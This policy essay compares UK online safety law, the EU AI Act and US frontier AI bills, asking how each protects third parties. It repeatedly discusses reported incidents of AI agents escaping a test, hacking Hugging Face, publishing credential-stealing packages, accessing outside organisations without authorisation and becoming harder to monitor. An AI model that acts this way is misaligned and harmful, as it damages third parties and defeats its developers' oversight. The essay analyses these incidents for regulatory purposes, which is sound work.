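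The fines so far have been much smaller and have mostly concerned child safety. Mondaq reports that early in 2026 Ofcom fined the pornography company 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no age checks and £50,000 for ignoring a request for information. Ofcom fined Kick Online Entertainment £800,000 and £30,000 for the same two failures. In September it opened an investigation into Pornhub's age checks.

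Fines on foreign services are harder to collect than to impose. The Act applies to foreign services with links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users. But 4chan, an American message board, refused to pay a £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in October 2025 for failing to answer an information request. It had already sued Ofcom in an American court before the fine. Ofcom has since provisionally found that 4chan also broke its safety duties.

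If a foreign provider refuses to cooperate, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. This threat has some effect, since several high-risk sites have blocked British users themselves. Blocking a forum keeps its content away from most British readers, but blocking a dangerous AI model would do much less, because an attacker overseas could still use the model to hack a British hospital. An AI regulator that relied on blocking would therefore protect British users better than it protected third parties.

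Ofcom's investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, shows how long enforcement against a large company can take. Ofcom opened the case on 12 January 2026 after people used Grok, an AI chatbot with an account on X, to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, without even a provisional finding. By then, X had fixed a flaw in its age checks that Ofcom had pointed out, and Ofcom had set aside the questions about children for now to concentrate on illegal content.

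Campaigners think Ofcom is too timid. Burrows complained in March 2026, in *Ofcom's failure on online safety is letting children down*, that the regulator had taken 11 months to rule against a suicide forum linked to at least 135 British deaths. He runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that supplied new evidence about the forum. He says Ofcom considered scaling back the case until bereaved parents and campaigners objected.

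Ofcom's chief executive defended its record in *Remarks by Melanie Dawes, Ofcom Chief Executive, at the NSPCC*, saying that most daily visits to pornography sites now required effective age checks. In September, Ofcom argued in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* that formal cases are slow and that other methods often prevent harm sooner. It also admitted that some of the riskiest services resist regulation most, and those services are the least likely to respond to informal requests.

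The best available figures show little change for children. Quinn's *Ofcom vows to 'force through' more online safety rules* reports Ofcom surveys from before and after the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. In both surveys, about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 said they had come across harmful content, although the share asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. The second survey came only four or five months after the change, so it is better evidence of how slowly companies adapt than of whether the law can work. The surveys also covered only what children saw online, so they could not measure harm to people who appear in content without using the service.

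### Free expression and cost

Providers have a reason to delete too much, because they risk a fine for leaving up an illegal post but usually risk only annoying a user if they delete a lawful one. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* warns of knock-on effects on the rights and freedoms of users and internet businesses. The 48-hour deadline could worsen over-deletion, since a politician could falsely describe an embarrassing but lawful photograph as an intimate image.

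The Act partly addresses this objection. Providers have duties about free expression and privacy, and users can complain when a provider removes their posts as illegal. The government has taken a power to demand further declarations or evidence from people who report intimate images, partly in fairness to other users. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of their effect on free expression. But a user whose lawful post is removed has to complain to the company that removed it, just as a woman who finds a deepfake of her online has to complain to the company that left it up.

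Compliance costs are hardest on small services. If a risk assessment costs £2,000, a hobby forum with 400 members pays £5 per member. A network with 20 million users could spend £200,000 and pay only 1p per user. Under the Act, the safety measures that count as proportionate depend partly on the provider's size, and Ofcom offers small services digital tools and guidance. But every regulated service that lets users share content, whatever its size, must assess the risk of illegal content.

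These objections would be weaker against a frontier AI regulator. Few companies train frontier models, and all of them are much larger than a hobby forum. A rule about how a developer isolates its agents during a test would not stop anyone from reading or saying anything. The free expression objection would be much stronger if the regulator decided which questions a model could answer.

### Chatbots and the 2026 powers

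Whether the 2023 Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. A user-to-user service lets users encounter content that other users have created, uploaded or shared. According to Ofcom, a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

Because of this boundary, the duties on illegal content applied to X once users shared Grok's deepfakes there. But Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, even if they were identical to those on X. In the earlier example, the 2023 Act might have placed no duties on the AI tool that produced the fake nude until the man posted the image elsewhere.

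Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers change this by amending the 2023 Act through regulations, to reduce the risks of harm to individuals in the United Kingdom from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The regulations could give chatbot providers the same duties on illegal content as social networks, let Ofcom demand information from providers and fine them, and cover foreign services with links to the United Kingdom. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress.

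The power refers to individuals rather than users, so regulations could require a chatbot provider to protect the woman in the deepfake before anyone posts the image, which would be a real improvement for third parties.

It is less clear that this power is enough. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, an MP asked what the government would do about warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited among other measures the new power, which he said could bring unregulated chatbots within the rules on illegal content. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then pointed out that pre-release work by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but cannot regulate them, had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of those instances were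 illegal and that the government would enforce the law robustly. The new power may help with images like Grok's, but it was a narrow answer to the first MP's question, which concerned much more than illegal content.

### A model that attacks a computer

The Hugging Face breach would fall almost entirely outside this regime, even with the 2026 power. OpenAI kept the main model involved in the breach for internal use, so it was not providing that model as an internet service. The agents wrote messages and code, but the damage came from running the code on someone else's servers and did not depend on anyone reading it.

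The 2023 Act also defines harm as physical or psychological harm. Hugging Face lost time, data and money, and a company can't suffer psychological harm. Hugging Face is also American, while the 2026 power concerns individuals in the United Kingdom. Ministers can use that power to rewrite many definitions in the 2023 Act, but Parliament expressly barred them from amending the section that defines harm.

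The power to deal with priority offences comes closer. Suppose a criminal uses a public chatbot to write a program that shuts down a British hospital's computers, and patients are physically harmed because doctors cannot see their records. Ministers can add crimes to the list of priority offences. If the list included computer hacking, regulations could require the chatbot's provider to reduce that risk, which would protect patients who had never heard of the chatbot. But the power would still depend on someone using the service to commit an offence, whereas no human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

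A takedown duty also depends on the harm staying in one place until a victim finds and reports it. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the attack was over and the company still did not know whom to complain to.

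## The EU AI Act: society as a whole, inside a single-market law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk that a model attacks computer systems or escapes human control, even if nobody uses it to publish anything. British online safety law mostly misses these dangers. The Act covers harm to people who have never used AI. But it is a law about the EU's internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member countries, and this limits which models it applies to.

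The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A model is essentially a set of trained weights, while a system puts a model to some use, for example as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that early versions covered only systems. Legislators added rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but did not fully adapt the older parts of the Act to fit them.

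### Four aims in one sentence

The European Commission's text of *Article 1* gives the Act these aims:

- to make the internal market work better
- to promote the adoption of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI
- to ensure "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights (a term that here extends to democracy, the rule of law and the environment) where AI systems could harm them
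- to support innovation

The original sentence joins the last two aims to the first two with "while". It does not rank the aims, because it has no equivalent of the "principal objective" in British energy law or the FCA's "secondary objective". A developer could argue that the market matters most because it comes first. The verbs slightly favour the public, since the Act must *ensure* protection but need only *promote* uptake and *support* innovation. But developers can still argue about how high a "high" level of protection needs to be, since it is not the highest possible level.

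The Act's first recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 1*, lists protection against the harmful effects of AI as an aim in its own right. Recitals explain the reasons for a law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they cannot override those articles.

The emphasis on the market is weaker evidence of legislators' priorities than it would be in a British Act, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Legislators who wanted safety rules for AI had to write them as market rules. Article 114 also requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when its proposals concern health or safety.

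The legal basis still has practical effects. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A Californian developer that sells a model in France therefore has to comply, but a model it keeps for its own research may not count as placed on the market.

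Article 1 sets the purpose of the whole Act, and no article sets a separate objective for the regulator. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI through the AI Office. An official choosing between a quicker release and a safer one must work out the priority from Article 1 and the duties the Act places on developers.

### Systemic risk

Those duties are much clearer about third parties. They apply to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others.

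Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on a model. Recital 110, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples.

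The definition of systemic risk can cover victims who don't use AI. Suppose a model can find and exploit a flaw in software that 300 European hospitals run. The developer must deal with that risk even if none of the hospitals is a customer. If the flaw existed only in software that one hospital had built in-house, the danger to that hospital might be just as great, but the risk would be much harder to call systemic. The definition therefore protects third parties as members of the public, and gives less help to someone who suffers an isolated loss.

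Oddly, even harm to society has to count as an impact on the market. This probably makes little difference, because anything bad enough to harm society as a whole would also disrupt trade.

Under Article 55, developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
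- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission says the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

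### A regulator inside the Commission

The Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models, as the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm. (This regulation, usually called the Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026.) National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

The Commission acts through its AI Office, one of its own departments, which lacks the legal independence of the FCA or the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both security and "tech sovereignty", the policy of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

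The AI Office both regulates and promotes AI. Its new scientific adviser will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also lets the office set up a regulatory sandbox for AI systems, partly to foster innovation. This is a milder version of the arrangement that the US Congress ended in 1974, when it separated nuclear regulation from promotion.

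The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission isn't exact, because most frontier developers are American and Europe has less reason to treat them leniently. The European Commission might instead be tempted to use enforcement to help European competitors. That would do little for third parties, who can be harmed as much by a European model as by an American one.

The EU AI Office's staff and budget may matter more than its independence in the short run. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

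### From a question to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can use them in a rising order of severity:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its purpose and a deadline, and that a developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
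2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.
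4. Under Article 101, it can impose a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for neglecting a systemic risk. The maximum for breaking the Act's bans, such as the new one on AI systems that make fake nudes, is 7% of turnover, or €1.4 billion for the same company. One justification for the difference is that a ban is easier to understand and obey than a duty to manage risk. But the Act's heaviest penalties then do not apply to the dangers that could hurt the most people.

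None of these powers requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The power to withdraw a model from the market also cannot help with a dangerous model that was never placed on the market.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

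Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the safety requests to the Hugging Face breach and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In September the Commission said it was also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

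Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports further questions from the Commission in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Campaign groups including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

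Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had complained of European "silence" after the Hugging Face breach. The complaint was a little unfair, because Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

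Four months of questions is not especially slow either, since Ofcom had made no provisional finding nine months into its investigation of X. It is more worrying that the Commission still had to ask in November how many incidents had occurred, which a regulator with its own engineers inside the companies might already have known.

### Who can complain

Several groups can bring a problem to the AI Office, but their rights differ:

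| Who | Route | Does it cover a frontier model's safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Complaint under Article 85 | No, only AI systems |
| Downstream providers, which build AI systems on someone else's model | Complaint under Article 89 | Yes |
| The scientific panel | Alert under Article 90 | Yes |
| People professionally connected to a developer | Whistleblower tool | Yes |

Most victims would look to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* (first row), which lets anyone submit a complaint about an AI system that the AI Office supervises. But the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models.

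Article 89 gives downstream providers "the right to lodge a complaint" that a model's developer has broken the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that this right also covers the systemic-risk duties. Suppose one hospital builds an appointments chatbot on a developer's model, and criminals use the same model to shut down a second hospital's computers. The first hospital can formally complain that the developer neglected the risk of cyberattacks, but the second hospital, which was attacked, can't. The Act protects society as a whole from systemic risk, but its complaint right favours business customers, much as utility law does.

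The scientific panel is outsiders' best chance of prompting the Commission to act. It has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The second hospital could send evidence to the panel, but the panel would not have to issue an alert, and the Commission would not have to act on one.

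The hospital could also write to the AI Office informally. A European Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens, though this gives nobody a right to an answer. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports about general-purpose models, but only from people with a professional connection to the developer or provider.

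Some third parties have better ways to complain. Since 2 December 2026, a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her has been able to complain about the AI system involved or enforce the new ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Copyright owners can complain to the developer. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* accepts complaints that the company has broken the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, but it directs people who want to report a security incident to a separate disclosure process, so the hospital has no equivalent formal complaint route under the Code.

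The hospital could still sue the developer under national law, but it would face the difficulties of proving fault and tracing the loss. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove fault and counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so injured patients might benefit but the hospital could not.

One argument against letting the public complain is that millions of people use these models, and a small office could spend all its time reading complaints about bad answers from chatbots. A system like Britain's super-complaints, which only certain organisations can bring, would largely solve this problem.

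### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

If victims cannot complain, the AI Office depends more on developers to report their own accidents. Article 55 requires them to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

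LawAI finds that this definition fits the Hugging Face breach badly. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, but "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models, just as they left models out of the third aim in Article 1.

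The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the word "self" implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice words its reporting requirement similarly. Neither document binds a court, but they are the most authoritative readings available until a court rules.

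Another difficulty is that the Act may not have covered the models at all. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But the agents involved also included some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement could bring the incident within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too.

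Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, instead thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) points out that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a contained test into the real world. Exempting research makes sense while it stays inside the company, but there was little reason to exempt OpenAI once the agents were running code on someone else's servers.

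LawAI's reading would protect third parties better, and EU courts do interpret laws in the light of their purpose. But Article 1 gives a court several purposes to choose from, and a developer could cite support for innovation as a reason to read the duty narrowly. LawAI's argument also relies on the chance involvement of a released model. If OpenAI had tested only the internal one, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. (American state laws have a similar weakness, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.)

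OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it. LawAI wants the Commission to clarify that developers must report attacks by their models and some near misses. It also wants the Commission to consider extending this duty to internal models that could foreseeably have a substantial impact in the EU, though it is unsure whether the Act allows such an extension.

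LawAI also raises the idea of a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. This would probably produce more reports. But a developer that had been careless with other people's computers might escape punishment by reporting the incident, so the protection should cover the act of reporting and still allow a fine for the carelessness.

### What the Omnibus changed

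Legislators signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, so it could not respond to the breach. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that it leaves the duties on general-purpose models in force. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the four aims are also unchanged, because the first amendment to Article 1 is to a later paragraph about support for smaller companies.

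The Omnibus's biggest change is to postpone the rules for most high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies could reasonably object to obeying rules before anyone had settled what the rules required in practice.

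But the delay harms third parties. A job applicant does not choose the software that rejects her, and she will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Legislators could have postponed only the duties that depended on the missing standards.

For frontier developers, the main change is that the AI Office will supervise more of their products. It already had sole charge of systems that a company built on its own model. It now also covers systems built by another company in the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one Google company trains a model and another turns it into a chatbot, a single regulator can examine both. This should help, because a model's dangers depend partly on the safeguards and tools built around it.

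The arrangement also gives the AI Office more work, so a recital in the Omnibus states that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office. The recital does not affect the EU's budget process or guarantee any particular number of staff.

It was sensible in July to leave the rules for general-purpose models alone, since enforcement was due to begin within weeks. Reopening them would have given developers a chance to lobby for weaker duties just before the Commission could enforce them. By September, however, lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to amend the Act to cover models still in testing, according to MLex.

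## The United States: laws against catastrophe with few regulators

The EU's AI Act has four aims, which its regulator has to balance. American states have mostly avoided saying what a regulator should aim for. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely instead on a definition of the harm that developers must guard against. The definition covers mass death, mass injury and enormous damage to property, whoever suffers them, so it protects third parties as fully as customers. But it excludes most of the harm that one person or company is likely to suffer. The officials who receive developers' reports also have little power to act on those reports.

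### California's definition of catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

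- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition includes harm from storing a model or using it internally, so a developer cannot avoid the law by never releasing its model. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which probably includes data. The EU's incident-reporting rule, by contrast, seems to cover only physical objects.

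Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

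The developer writes the framework, so it decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are enough. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, but no official has to approve the framework. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore comply by describing them honestly and keeping to them. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the Act does not impose a duty to take such care.

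### An attack, a suicide and a data breach

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down the computers of 200 hospitals and 60 patients die. SB 53's definition covers the attack if AI agents carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, but probably not if a criminal directed it and used a model to write the code. The first item in the list covers help with four kinds of weapon, which do not include computer code, and the second excludes attacks that a human supervises. The threshold also applies to a single incident, so a criminal who attacked the hospitals one at a time over a year might never reach it.

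The definition also excludes the suicide of a teenager who has spent months talking to a chatbot. One death is far below the threshold, and sixty such deaths would probably count as separate incidents. The chatbot has not done any of the three things on the list either. California deals with this danger to users in a separate law, SB 243 of 2025, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue.

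The Hugging Face breach meets part of the definition. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers without human direction and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and the cost was presumably well below the $1 billion threshold.

A small breach can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because a model that breaks into one company might later break into a power station. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover models that get around oversight during internal use, so OpenAI could not ignore that possibility. But the duty to report accidents is narrower. A "critical safety incident" must involve one of the following:

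- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived it.

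The high threshold is defensible because it keeps the law focused on disasters too large for ordinary lawsuits to put right and saves developers from reporting every bad answer. But officials need to hear about small accidents to prevent large ones. California could have kept the high threshold for catastrophic risk and set a much lower one for reporting.

### Who receives the reports

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a hospital that has been harmed can file a report, which it cannot do through the EU's complaint tool. However, the office is required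 to review only the reports from developers and may ignore those from the public.

The Act doesn't give the office an objective, or any power to inspect a developer or delay a release. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that maximum is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but faces no penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

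Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips" and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act does make tips more likely, because it protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

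### New York's office and Illinois's audits

The three states use the "same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They differ mainly in who oversees developers and how:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
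| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops that ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

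The amended Act creates something closer to a regulator. The new office sits in the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers, and developers pay its costs. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. It can also recommend changes to the law each year and make rules.

Section 1429 of the Act also gives the office something like a purpose. The office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that it determines will "facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose" of the Act. In its findings, the legislature states that it intends "to create more transparency". The office could therefore ask a developer for more information about a dangerous model, but it would struggle to use this clause to require the developer to make the model safer.

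Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic supported it. The bill's annual audits have "no analog in California or New York law", as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts it. The audits and most of the other duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

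The auditors check whether a developer has complied with its own framework, as National Law Review explains. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the audits would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. If a developer promises in its framework to test models on isolated computers, an auditor can check the records to see whether it did. A promise of "appropriate" security would be more open to dispute. For third parties, the main weakness is that a developer with a poor framework can pass the audit.

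California legislators have considered regulating auditors too. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. This could make audits more trustworthy, but the bill would not require any developer to be audited.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would go further than any of the three states' laws. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, a power no state official has.

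The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's, but also includes help in developing a "cyber weapon". It would therefore cover the criminal who used a model to write the code for the attack on 200 hospitals. The bill would also make loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

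Large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary and pay for an annual audit of whether they comply with their frameworks. The bill would forbid an unregistered large developer from operating a frontier model, as a licensing system would, but it gives no safety grounds for refusing registration. To register, a developer would pay a fee and supply its name, addresses, owners and contacts.

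"Very large" developers, defined as companies that over three years have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would face a tougher check. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The verifier would assess internal models too, and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

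The bill has no section stating the Under Secretary's purpose. The closest equivalent is the standard verifiers would apply, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet this standard if its safeguards were adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A standard that requires only that a model's benefits outweigh its risks protects third parties poorly. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs third parties $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the benefits outweigh the risk by four to one. A safeguard costing $100 million would halve the risk and prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, but the developer meets the standard without it. The standard also lets the developer impose more risk on third parties as the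 model becomes more valuable to its users.

Under American nuclear law, a reactor's benefits cannot lower the standard of adequate protection, and British safety regulators treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. It allows emergency orders without weighing benefits, but only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Putting the official responsible for AI security in the Commerce Department adds to the problem, because the department's founding law directs it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. The department would both promote and regulate the AI industry, a combination Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. The Secretary would appoint the official, an Under Secretary, and could issue or refuse an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement.

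### One federal law or several state laws

The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

A frontier model can injure people in every state, and requiring three sets of paperwork doesn't protect them three times as well as requiring one. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, third parties in most states would gain protection that their own legislatures have not given them. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules, unless the federal government had already brought a case over the same violation. The bill would leave in place general laws and state laws protecting children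 from harmful AI systems, so California could keep its rules for companion chatbots.

A lenient Under Secretary could set weak requirements for the whole country, which states could enforce but not strengthen. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but could not lower them if smaller models became dangerous. A safer bill would let states keep stricter rules, at least until the federal ones had proved adequate.

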